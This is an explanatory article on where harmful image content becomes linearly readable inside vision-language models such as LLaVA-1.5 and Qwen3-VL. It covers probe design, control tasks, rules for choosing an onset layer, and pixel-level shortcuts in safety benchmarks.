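# Where harmful image content becomes readable inside vision-language models

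## How an image travels through a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about screenshots. Most open vision-language models join three networks. An image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, a small projector maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, and the language model, called the language backbone, writes the answer.

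An input can be harmful because the image shows something harmful or because a harmless image comes with a harmful request. For the model to refuse such inputs, or for a filter to flag them, a simple computation must be able to tell them apart from harmless ones somewhere in the network. The depth at which this becomes possible matters because a filter cannot detect harm at a layer where it is not yet readable, and safety training of the language backbone cannot use details that the encoder has discarded.

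### From pixels to an answer in LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient first case because it has only three parts, all of them public. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from the image encoder of the older model CLIP, a two-layer projector and the chat model Vicuna (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Newer models are far more capable, but many keep the same three-part layout.

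Suppose a user uploads a photograph of spoiled food and asks how to serve the dish, an example from *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The software first pads the photograph to a square and scales it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder is a vision transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced for image recognition. It cuts the picture into 576 patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 by 14 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch's 588 colour values (14 × 14 × 3) into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds to it a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The encoder also puts one extra vector, the class or CLS token, at the front of the sequence. This token belongs to no patch and starts out identical for every image,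 and the encoder uses it to gather a summary of the whole picture.

These 577 vectors pass through 24 layers, each with two steps. In the attention step, every vector takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the others. In the second step, a small network processes each vector on its own. Both steps add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it:

z′(ℓ) = z(ℓ−1) + attention(z(ℓ−1))

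z(ℓ) = z′(ℓ) + network(z′(ℓ))

Here z(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and the formulas leave out a rescaling before each step. The layers are called residual because each one adds to the vectors it receives. The vector for a patch after layer 15 is its starting vector plus everything the first fifteen layers added, so a feature that appears early can remain to the end unless later additions cancel or obscure it. The vectors keep the same number of entries, so a researcher can run the same test after every layer. Because patches exchange information through attention from the first layer on, the vector for a patch in the middle of the plate soon describes more than that patch.

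What the encoder learns to represent depends on its training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet with a contrastive objective. Each training step computes one vector for each image and each text in a batch of N pairs, then adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs become more similar and the N² − N false pairs less so. With their batch size of 32,768, each step contrasts the true pairs with more than a billion false ones. The objective does not label any image as harmful. The vectors will distinguish spoiled food, blood or a weapon to the extent that doing so helps match images with their texts.

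*MMRL++* (2025) describes how CLIP matches images with texts: it takes the CLS token after the last layer and uses a learned map to project it into a space that images and texts share. The matching doesn't use the patch vectors from the 24th and last layer, but it does depend on those from the 23rd, because the CLS token draws on them in its final attention step. LLaVA takes its image features from the 23rd layer. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues compared features from the last two layers for the first LLaVA model. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 90.92% with features from the second-to-last layer and 89.96% with features from the last. They suspected that the last layer concentrates on global, abstract properties and the one before it keeps more local detail. A difference of about one percentage point on one benchmark is weak evidence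 for that explanation, but Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation page still lists the second-to-last layer as the default.

*Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that LLaVA-1.5 also drops the CLS token, which CLIP uses to summarize the image, and passes on only the 576 patch vectors. The language model therefore never receives the one vector that CLIP's training shaped directly. A researcher who finds harm readable in CLIP's final summary vector still has to measure whether the patch vectors one layer earlier contain the same information in a form that the rest of LLaVA-1.5 can use.

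The projector then handles each patch vector separately. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it converts each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the length of Vicuna's word vectors. For the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with the encoder and language model frozen. They then trained the projector and language model together on conversations about images. They never updated the encoder, so anything it represents about harm comes from CLIP's training on web captions, not from later safety training.

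The 576 projected vectors take the place of word vectors in the prompt. The term "visual token" covers both these vectors and the patch vectors inside the encoder. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes the usual order as the system prompt, then the image, then the user's question. The sequence passes through Vicuna's 32 layers, which are residual like the encoder's. The vector at the last position of the prompt determines the probabilities for the first word of the answer. The model appends a word and computes the next until the answer is complete. A trace of the spoiled food that shapes this answer has therefore passed through 23 encoder layers, the projector and up to 32 layers of the backbone.

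### Designs that change the route

The number of visual tokens differs between models. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), InternVL3.5-14B takes larger images, of 448 by 448 pixels, and merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one, leaving the language model 256 visual tokens for a single view. After this merging, a small hate symbol on a jacket shares its vector with more of the jacket than it did in the encoder.

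A more consequential change gives the backbone access to several encoder layers at once. Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) has the familiar three modules, with a SigLIP-2 encoder in place of CLIP. But it also takes features from three levels of the encoder, sends each through its own projector, and adds the results to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the backbone. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) goes further with an experimental version of LLaVA-1.5 that takes features from every fourth of the 24 encoder layers and feeds them into every fourth layer of the backbone. In plain LLaVA-1.5, a feature that is readable at encoder layer 10 can affect the answer only through whatever the next 13 layers preserve of it. These newer designs can send intermediate features to the backbone without passing them through the remaining encoder layers.

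Qwen also trained differently. The first stage updated only the projector. Qwen then trained the vision encoder, projector and language model together, using about a trillion tokens in the second stage alone. We therefore cannot assume that measurements on the public SigLIP-2 weights hold for Qwen3-VL's encoder layers.

Cross-attention models keep the image out of the text sequence. Extra layers inside the language model let the text vectors draw on the image vectors, and a learned gate sets how strongly they do so. Liu and colleagues mention Flamingo, an early example from DeepMind, as an alternative to their own simple projector. Because the backbone of such a model contains no visual tokens to follow from layer to layer, a researcher can only study when the text vectors inside it begin to carry information about the image.

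Perception layers are even harder to identify in natively multimodal models. Developers train these models as one network on text and images from the start, and the purest form has no separately trained encoder. The same layers process pieces of pictures and pieces of words, so there is no boundary between perception and language. Researchers can still test each layer for a trace of spoiled food, but calling some of them perception layers requires a working definition, such as the layers before ordinary objects become readable.

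### Why a later request leaves the visual tokens unchanged

Inside the encoder, every patch can use information from every other patch. The language backbone uses causal attention, so each position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. This restriction is necessary because language models learn by predicting the next word, which must not be available to them in advance.

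Under this rule, if the picture comes before the request in a prompt, the request cannot affect the visual tokens at any layer. When the visual tokens enter the backbone, they depend only on the picture. In the first layer, each one can draw only on the system prompt and on visual tokens at or before its own position, so it still contains nothing of the request. Each later layer works on the previous layer's outputs under the same restriction. The visual tokens are therefore the same whether the user asks how to serve the spoiled dish or asks for a description of it.

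Zhang and colleagues checked this at layers 4, 11, 23 and 35 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layers 3, 7, 15 and 23 of the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B. They swapped or blanked out the request while keeping the total prompt length constant, then recorded the largest change in the visual tokens' hidden states, which are the vectors the network holds for those tokens after a given layer. The change was exactly 0.0 at every layer tested. When they put the request before the image, the visual tokens' hidden states in deep layers changed by up to 155.7. This shows that the request now reaches the visual tokens, but not how much it alters their content, because the change is measured in raw activation units, which have no natural scale.

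*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports a similar pattern using the cosine similarity between visual tokens at layer 18 and the same tokens when the model gets the image alone. Putting a question before the image lowered the average similarity to 0.86, and the lowest similarity was 0.62. With the question after the image, the average was 0.91. The causal mask prevents a later question from affecting the visual tokens, so some other difference between the prompts must explain why this figure is below 1. When the question already came before the image, repeating it afterward left the visual tokens identical, with a similarity of 1.000.

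The result holds only for text that comes after the image. A system prompt usually precedes the image and can influence the visual tokens, so an operator's instruction to look out for dangerous food might change them even though the user's later question cannot. Earlier turns of a conversation can also influence them when the user uploads the picture in a later turn. The user's question can sometimes precede the image too. In training the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues chose at random whether the first question came before or after the image, although the standard prompt format for LLaVA-1.5 puts the image first. The result also does not apply to a model that lets image positions attend to later text.

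### Depicted, written and situational harm

How much this limits a detector depends on the kind of harm. Depicted harm is visible in the image itself, as in a photograph of a flag with a swastika. Recognising the symbol does not require the user's request, although a history teacher and a propagandist may deserve different answers about it. Visual tokens can therefore, in principle, carry everything needed to detect depicted harm.

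Written harm is harmful text inside an image, such as a screenshot of a typed death threat. The encoder receives the words as shapes, and they become harmful content only in a network that can read them. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP learns some ability to read text in images during training, so a trace of the words' meaning could appear as early as the encoder. The meaning might instead first appear in the language backbone, if the encoder passes on the letters without much of their sense.

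Situational harm arises when a harmless image is paired with a harmless-looking request. Describing a photograph of a spoiled dish is safe, and so is suggesting how to serve fresh food, but suggesting how to serve the spoiled dish is dangerous. A rule that considers only the image or only the request cannot identify this harm. When the image comes first in the prompt, the visual tokens are the same for the safe and the unsafe request, so no detector that reads only those tokens can tell the two apart, whatever layer it reads and however well it is trained. The visual tokens can still show that the food has spoiled, but Zhang and colleagues look for the full judgement at the last token of the prompt, because that token can draw on both the image and the complete request.

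### Readable, used, acted on

When a researcher finds a trace of the spoiled food at some layer, three claims are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the harm is readable there, which usually means that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, can predict it for new images. A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing it would change the output. The third is that the model acts on the harm by refusing, warning or answering in some other safe way.

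Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example from ordinary vision. Probes had detected the left-to-right order of objects in the visual tokens. To test whether the model used that information to answer, the researchers swapped tokens between the left and right sides of two images. Swapping whole strips, including the background, changed the model's answer to match the swap, but swapping only the tokens on the objects did not do so reliably. This showed that the model used the information and that a good part of it was in background patches.

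A network can also receive information and make almost no use of it. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) shows this in Qwen3-VL, which receives features from the image encoder's final layer and three sets of intermediate features. The researchers recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, took some features from the altered picture and the rest from the original, and asked for the object's colour. In the 8B and 32B models, altering the final-layer features turned 65–74% of the answers blue, while altering all three sets of intermediate features turned none. The intermediate features did matter in a test with striped shapes on the 32B model, where conflicting intermediate features switched 20% of answers when the main image was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Whether a model uses a piece of information can thus depend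 on what other information it has. Harmful content may behave differently from colours and stripes, but these experiments are reason enough not to assume that a model uses information just because it receives it.

Whether a model acts on information has to be judged from its answer. A model might mention the mould when asked to describe the plate, which shows that it uses the information, and still suggest a garnish when asked how to serve it. Zhang and colleagues state that their probes can't show whether a model acts on information, since they did not measure the models' own responses. Nor does a refusal show that a model recognised harmful content in a photograph, because it may be reacting to the wording of the request and would have refused with any picture attached. Refusals can even depend on which encoder layer supplies the image features. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani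 and colleagues (2025) kept a harmless photograph and a harmful question fixed, and LLaVA-1.5 went from a safe answer to a harmful one when they changed that layer.

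## How probes measure the depth at which a concept becomes readable

To find the depth at which harm becomes readable, a researcher trains a small classifier on the hidden states after each layer and compares how well these classifiers label new images. This takes little computation. Once Zhang and colleagues had saved their models' hidden states, their analyses took seconds on an ordinary processor. Interpreting the scores is harder, because a classifier may separate harmful from harmless images by their colours or by the collection they came from. The same scores can also give several different onset layers, depending on the rule used to define the onset.

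### Training one probe per layer

Suppose a researcher wants to find the layer of LLaVA-1.5's image encoder at which photographs of weapons become distinguishable from other photographs. The researcher freezes the encoder so that training a classifier cannot change the encoder's representations. They then run each photograph through the encoder once and save the 576 patch vectors after every layer.

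Pooling then reduces these vectors to one vector h per photograph and layer. Often h is the average of the patch vectors, but it can be the vector of a single token, such as the CLS token in the encoder or the last token of the prompt in the language backbone. A pistol that covers six patches contributes about 1% of the average, so a probe on the average can miss a small object that a probe on single patches would find.

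A linear probe turns the pooled vector into a score:

s = w · h + b

The vector w contains one weight for each of the 1,024 entries of h, and b is a constant. Zhang and colleagues fit their probes by ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the label of photograph i, for example 1 for a weapon and 0 for anything else. The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly (Zhang and colleagues use 10). Without it, a probe with 1,024 weights and a constant can almost always fit any labelling of 1,025 photographs exactly, even if the labels are random. The penalty makes such accidental fits less likely, but the probe must still be tested on photographs not used in training to find out whether it has learned something general.

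The usual measure on these unseen photographs is the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful image gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on where the researcher draws the line between "harmful" and "harmless". The position of that line can make a large difference. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) showed 600 pairs of a safe and an unsafe scene to the small model Qwen3.5-2B and computed its odds of answering "unsafe" rather than "safe" for each scene. The odds were higher for the unsafe scene in 88.0% of the pairs, but the model labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. In the other correctly ordered pairs, it gave both scenes the same label.

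A simpler way to get a direction w needs no fitting at all. The researcher averages the hidden states of the harmful images, averages those of the harmless images, and subtracts:

w = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The difference of class means can separate harmful from harmless images less well than a trained probe. Suppose each hidden state has two entries. The first is a harm signal (+1 or −1) plus the picture's brightness, and the second is the brightness alone. Brightness has the same distribution in both classes, with a standard deviation of 3. The class means then differ only in the first entry, so their difference gives w = (2, 0). The resulting score mixes harm with brightness and reaches an AUROC of about 0.68 if brightness is normally distributed. A trained probe can find w = (1, −1), which subtracts the brightness and separates the classes perfectly. With real hidden states, a curve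 based on class means may therefore rise at a later layer than a curve from trained probes.

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, used a method between the two. They took the difference of class means and rescaled it by the scatter within each class, which gives noisy directions less weight. For each domain, such as finance or social media, they used 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts to compute this direction at every layer of several text-only language models. They then kept the layer with the highest AUROC on 100 further prompts and trained an ordinary linear classifier there. This is a sensible way to build a filter, but it finds the layer where the classes are easiest to separate, which can be much deeper than the layer where they first become separable.

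### Depth changes how easy harm is to read

It is tempting to think that harm is absent from the early layers and that the encoder adds it later. This cannot be right, because everything the encoder computes about a picture comes from the picture. The data processing inequality states this formally. If Y is the label, X the input and t any computation on X, then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The vectors after layer 15 are a function of the vectors after layer 14, so all of them together cannot tell us more about the presence of a weapon. The pixels already contain everything. Neuroscientists know the same problem as "decoding from the retina", according to *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021): an observer may be able to work out from retinal activity which object a person is looking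 at, but that doesn't mean the retina recognises objects.

The inequality covers all the vectors at a layer together, but a probe usually reads only one token or an average. A single token can gain information from one layer to the next. The CLS token and the last token of the prompt, for example, contain no information about the image until they receive it from the patches. A rising curve for such a token may mean that the network has moved information there, made it easier to read, or both.

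Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that fits what probes measure. They ask how well an observer can predict the label when restricted to a set V of permitted prediction methods, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log f[x](y) that any method f in V can achieve

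where f[x](y) is the probability that f assigns to the correct label y after receiving x. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

In an invented example, half the photographs are harmful. Without any input, the best prediction is 50%, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the best linear probe at layer 4 always assigns 60% to the correct label, 0.74 bits of uncertainty remain, so the usable information is 0.26 bits. If the best probe at layer 16 always assigns 90%, the usable information is 0.85 bits. The information a linear probe can use has more than tripled between the two layers, even though the mutual information has stayed the same or fallen.

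Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information. In principle, a message encrypted with a known public key carries as much information as the plain text, because unlimited computation could recover it. A reader with ordinary computing power learns almost nothing from the message until someone decrypts it. Decryption makes the information usable without adding mutual information, and the layers of an encoder can do the same with information about harm in a picture.

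The onset layer of a concept depends on the kind of probe used. Xu and colleagues show that adding to the set of permitted prediction methods can never increase the remaining uncertainty. A probe with its own hidden layers may therefore detect harmful content at an earlier layer than a linear probe does. A probe as powerful as the whole encoder could detect it from the pixels, and would put the onset of nearly every visible concept at layer 0.

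Restricting the probe to a linear function avoids this, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which linear probes missed structure that non-linear methods recovered more naturally. A linear probe may also make the opposite error, separating two classes that lie so close together that the network itself can hardly use the difference. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) makes this precise for pairs of features. Both features can be linearly separable at one layer even though there may be no small network after it that makes "both are present" linearly separable.

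### Control tasks

Even a linear probe does some of the work itself. To estimate how much, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on labels that have no meaning. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and the task of marking each word as a noun, a verb or another of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising individual words and memorising the tag of each. The difference between the two accuracies is the selectivity:

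selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task of memorising arbitrary tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because the more powerful probe was far better at memorising arbitrary tags but barely more accurate on parts of speech, its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

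Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read, which helps a probe memorise. An encoder's early layers could similarly help a harm probe memorise if they make it easy to recognise, for example, the lighting of one photo collection.

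Random labels for images must follow some property that the test images share with the training images. With text, a probe can memorise a word's random label and apply it when the word recurs in a new sentence. Most photographs occur only once, and a probe cannot predict a label assigned at random to a photograph it was not trained on.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning recover the right answer when researchers transplant them. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The paper uses two controls to check for this. One gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average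 AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position. A probe for harmful images could similarly rely on the source of the photograph. A researcher could test this by shuffling the harm labels among pictures from the same website or dataset and checking how much of the AUROC remains.

However, low selectivity does not always discredit a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control tasks rely on the assumption that hidden states cannot help a probe predict the random labels. The study's prompt-based probe learned 74.48% of the random tags, although other tests indicated that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. If hidden states make word identity easy to read, any probe will do well on the control task, so selectivity is best treated as one baseline among several.

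### One curve, several onset layers

Once a researcher has an AUROC for every layer, a rule must turn the curve into an onset layer, the first layer at which the concept counts as readable. Consider an invented experiment on an encoder with 24 layers. A classifier that receives only simple pixel statistics reaches an AUROC of 0.72. The probes give these results, where layer 0 stands for the patch vectors before the first layer:

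| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (invented) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Four reasonable-looking rules give four different answers:

| Rule | AUROC required | Onset layer |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.65 at two measured layers in a row | 0.65 | 0 |
| At least 0.10 above the pixel baseline | 0.82 | 8 |
| At least 0.90 | 0.90 | 12 |
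| At least 95% of the peak | 0.912 | 16 |

The 0.65 rule ignores the pixel baseline, so it counts harm as readable at layer 0, where the probe does hardly better than a classifier that uses only colour. The baseline rule finds the layer where a probe on the hidden states clearly outperforms that classifier. A fixed level of 0.90 suits an engineer who needs a filter of a certain quality. The peak rule shows where most of the improvement is complete, but it depends on the highest of several noisy values. Layer 12 falls 0.002 short of the peak rule's threshold, and with 100 harmful and 100 harmless test images, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.91 is about 0.02. A second sample of photographs could easily move this onset from layer 16 to layer 12. An onset at layer 8 means only that the curve crossed the threshold somewhere after layer 4.

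The 0.65 rule comes from *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Ghosh, Kumar and Garg trained probes to predict from a question whether a language model's sampled answers would disagree with each other. They measured 21 depths and required an AUROC of at least 0.65 at two consecutive depths to count as an onset. The average onset came after 7% of the layers for factual questions and 28% for reasoning problems. But a classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the onset-layer probe in 12 of 24 cases, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions. The early onsets may therefore reflect the wording of the questions rather than anything the model computed. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) guards against this in one of its tests of moral content in language models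 by requiring the probe to beat a word-based classifier by at least 10 percentage points. The pixel rule in the invented example serves the same purpose for images.

The order in which two concepts become readable tends to be more robust than their onset layers. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) varied the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, and the onset layers changed. On one dataset, the concept behind a question became readable before the correctness of the answer at every threshold, in all five models where correctness was readable. On the other dataset, this order weakened only when the threshold was very close to the peak. "Weapons become readable before hate symbols" may therefore be a safer conclusion than "weapons become readable at layer 8", provided the curves for both concepts come from the same procedure.

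Requiring a result to hold across several consecutive layers protects less against chance findings than one might expect. Because the layers are residual, neighbouring ones have similar hidden states and similar errors. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) generated 65 stages of artificial hidden states with strongly correlated noise and added a weak signal from stage 20 onward. Requiring three consecutive stages above a chance threshold put the onset at stage 1. Requiring five correctly put it at stage 20, although the uncertainty interval still spanned 22 stages.

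To set their threshold, the researchers shuffle the labels, train probes at every layer on that same shuffle, and repeat this 100 times, which yields 100 complete curves of chance scores. At each layer, the real score must exceed the 96th of the 100 ordered chance scores. Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlation between neighbouring layers, so the researchers can also count how often a rule finds a false onset. On a model that predicts protein structures, the three-layer rule did so in 12–17% of the shuffled curves and the five-layer rule in 4–7%, close to the intended 5%. The number of layers has to be calibrated for each network, since five layers make up about a fifth of a 24-layer encoder.

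In the same protein model, the concept of interest was readable above chance at all 48 layers, so the onset could not distinguish between cases. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had prepared a second measure for this situation: the first layer that reaches 90% of the total gain over the starting value. In the invented example above, that threshold is an AUROC of 0.938, which is first reached at layer 16. The measure suits harm datasets in which some signal is present from the start.

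### Benchmarks that give away their labels

Many harm datasets are of this kind. Zhang and colleagues examined five public benchmarks of images and requests labelled safe or unsafe. Before running any vision-language model, they summarised each picture by the colours in a coarse grid and trained a linear classifier on these numbers.

| Benchmark | Image-request pairs | AUROC from pixel statistics |
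|---|---|---|
| MSSBench | 1,200 | 0.586 |
| VSCBench | 1,788 | 0.593 |
| MOSSBench (type 2) | 76 | 0.895 |
| VLGuard | 1,558 | 0.989 |
| MMSafeAware | 1,452 | 1.000 |

A linear rule on coarse colours cannot recognise a weapon or a dangerous situation, so the safe and unsafe pictures in VLGuard and MMSafeAware must differ in some other way that such a rule can detect, perhaps in their origin or format. The encoder's patch vectors before the first layer are computed directly from the colour values, so they contain the same cues. Without a pixel baseline, a researcher who trains probes on either benchmark could wrongly conclude that harm is decodable before the first layer runs. Averaging over patches discards the position of each colour, which may weaken the effect, but it is not a reliable safeguard.

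A low score on this test does not show that a benchmark is free of superficial cues either. MSSBench has the lowest pixel score of the five, yet Barrios and Barrios correctly labeled 82.3% of its 1,200 chat cases using only image size, by marking an image as unsafe if its longer side exceeded 640 pixels. Of seven commercial models they tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. The rule works because the safe images come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, while the unsafe ones come from the web.

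When Barrios and Barrios scaled all the images to the same size, the two models with the best rankings performed almost as well as before, so those models had not relied on size. The result is less reassuring for probes, because the models answered from their general training, whereas a probe learns from the benchmark's own labels. It will use any difference between COCO and web pictures that helps it predict those labels, including differences in photographic style, which resizing does not remove. Barrios and Barrios have released a corrected set of 88 image pairs on which the size rule falls to 50%, but they warn that these images may still differ in style.

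Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the averaged visual tokens, which cannot contain information from the request that follows. On held-out images, the best of these probes reached AUROCs between 0.876 and 0.899 on VSCBench and MSSBench. They consider this a shortcut because the benchmarks are meant to test whether a model uses the image and request together. Researchers studying depicted harm, however, hope to find a signal in the image alone. It is unclear whether the probes detect hazards or only the source of the photographs.

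Using the same photograph for safe and unsafe cases removes every image shortcut, but a probe can then separate the cases from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues took 198 images from MOSSBench, each paired with one harmless and one harmful request. A probe given only the image necessarily scored exactly 0.5. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B given both the image and the request reached 0.939. When they replaced every photograph with a uniform grey canvas, the score rose to 0.9645, so the wording of the requests was enough to separate the cases. Even among the 133 pairs that contained no word from an 80-word list of hazard terms, the grey-canvas probe reached 0.976.

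Barrios and Barrios found a similar weakness in HoliSafe, another benchmark with shared images. Given no image, the best of their 14 models ranked HoliSafe's requests with an AUROC of 0.914.

### A test that needs both the scene and the request

Studying situational harm requires a dataset in which neither the image nor the text alone is enough to identify the harm. Zhang and colleagues built one from the 300 chat cases of MSSBench. Each case has a safe scene, a hazardous scene and two action requests that are dangerous only in the hazardous scene. They added observation requests, which only ask for a description of the image. The full set has 600 groups, each combining the two scenes with one action request and one observation request. Of the four combinations in a group, only the hazardous scene with the action request is unsafe.

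The main measure is the share of groups in which a probe gives the unsafe combination the highest score. A rule that uses only the image must give the hazardous scene the same score with either request, so the unsafe combination ties with a safe one and the rule can be right at most half the time. A rule that uses only the request has the same problem with the two action requests, so the limit for both rules is 0.500. The limit is higher for an AUROC over all the data. An image-only rule can rank the unsafe combination above both combinations with the safe scene and tie it with the remaining safe combination, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 5/6, or about 0.833. An AUROC of 0.83 on this dataset therefore does not show that a probe uses the image and request jointly.

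Probes on the last token of the prompt ranked the unsafe combination first in 95.8% of the groups at layer 11 of Qwen3-VL-8B and in 93.0% at layer 7 of SmolVLM2-2.2B, far above the 50.0% limit. The hidden states at these layers therefore contain information about both the image and the request that a linear probe can read.

A probe can score well on pairs of images and requests even if the model has not combined the image with the request. Zhang and colleagues ran each image with a neutral placeholder request and each request with a grey canvas, then joined the two hidden states end to end, so no layer had processed the real image and the real request together. Probes on these joined states still scored 0.930 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.859 for SmolVLM2-2.2B.

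Some arithmetic explains the result. Let x be 1 for a hazardous scene and 0 for a safe one, and let a be 1 for an action request and 0 for an observation request. The sum x + a − 1.5 is positive only when both are 1:

| Scene | Request | x + a − 1.5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Observation | −1.5 | Safe |
| Hazardous | Observation | −0.5 | Safe |
| Safe | Action | −0.5 | Safe |
| Hazardous | Action | +0.5 | Unsafe |

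"Hazardous scene and action request" is a linear threshold on two separate features. When a linear probe reads two joined vectors, its score is a sum of one part for the image and one part for the text:

s = w(image) · h(image) + w(text) · h(text) + b

If the first part of a joined state encodes the hazard and the second encodes the intention to act, the probe itself combines them. The probe can also do this when it reads the model's last token, where both features may be present without influencing each other. Genuine joint states scored higher than joined ones, by 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.1 points for SmolVLM2-2.2B. The 2.8-point difference is within measurement uncertainty, and neither difference identifies a mechanism that combines the two features.

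A stricter test would use a label that no such sum can produce, such as "exactly one of the two is present" (XOR). For any score of the form f(x) + g(a), the scores of the two combinations with exactly one feature add up to the same total as the scores of the other two, so they cannot both be higher than both others. A probe that reads XOR from the last token would show that the network had computed something from the two features together. It would still not show a safety judgement. *Compressed Computation* (2025) recounts that XOR combinations of features are commonly readable in neural networks.

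Because XOR features are widespread, a probe can also learn one of them instead of the intended concept. If a hazard probe is trained only on observation requests, "hazard" and "hazard XOR action request" are the same label. A probe that has learned the second will give reversed answers on action requests. *Compressed Computation* gives some reason to expect a probe to learn the plain feature, because reading XOR took larger weights in its small model and regularisation penalises large weights. Training the probe on both kinds of request is more reliable.

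Two weaknesses in the four-way data make it unclear what x and a measure. The scenes come from MSSBench, so the probe may have learned "web photograph and action request". The observation requests come from a list of only eight, so the probe may recognise their phrasing. The probe's results are consistent with this. At layer 11 of Qwen3-VL-8B, it separated the two kinds of request perfectly when the image was the same (AUROC 1.000) and the two scenes slightly less well when the request was the same (0.958). The 0.500 limit rules out a shortcut through one modality, but not a combination of two shortcuts, one in each modality.

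The signal also weakens with depth. At the last layer tested, the share of correctly ranked groups fell to 0.831 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.556 in SmolVLM2-2.2B, both below the results for joined states at that layer. An onset layer marks where a concept first becomes readable, but the concept may be less readable at the same token in later layers.

### Controls for an onset claim

The photographs used to test a probe must not appear in its training data. In MSSBench, each photograph appears with several requests and always has the same label. When Zhang and colleagues split the data by request, 58.5% of the records shared a photograph with a record on the other side of the split, and the probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's visual tokens reached an AUROC of 0.982. Keeping all records of the same photograph together lowered the AUROC to 0.899. Exact file size alone identified the photographs well enough to recover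 all the held-out labels, so the higher score could partly reflect the probe recognising photographs from training.

Testing probes on images from a new source is harder and can change how accuracy varies with depth. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 categories of harmful text on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On test prompts from the same datasets, mean accuracy was about 0.90 and high at almost every layer, which would put the onset near the beginning of the network. On harmful prompts and school mathematics problems from two other datasets, mean accuracy fell to between 0.60 and 0.65, and the probes on attention outputs detected harmful prompts well only in the middle layers. Each category had only 10 harmful prompts, so the probes had little chance to learn general features, but datasets of harmful images can be small too. The probes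 of Zhang and colleagues also transferred poorly from one image benchmark to another.

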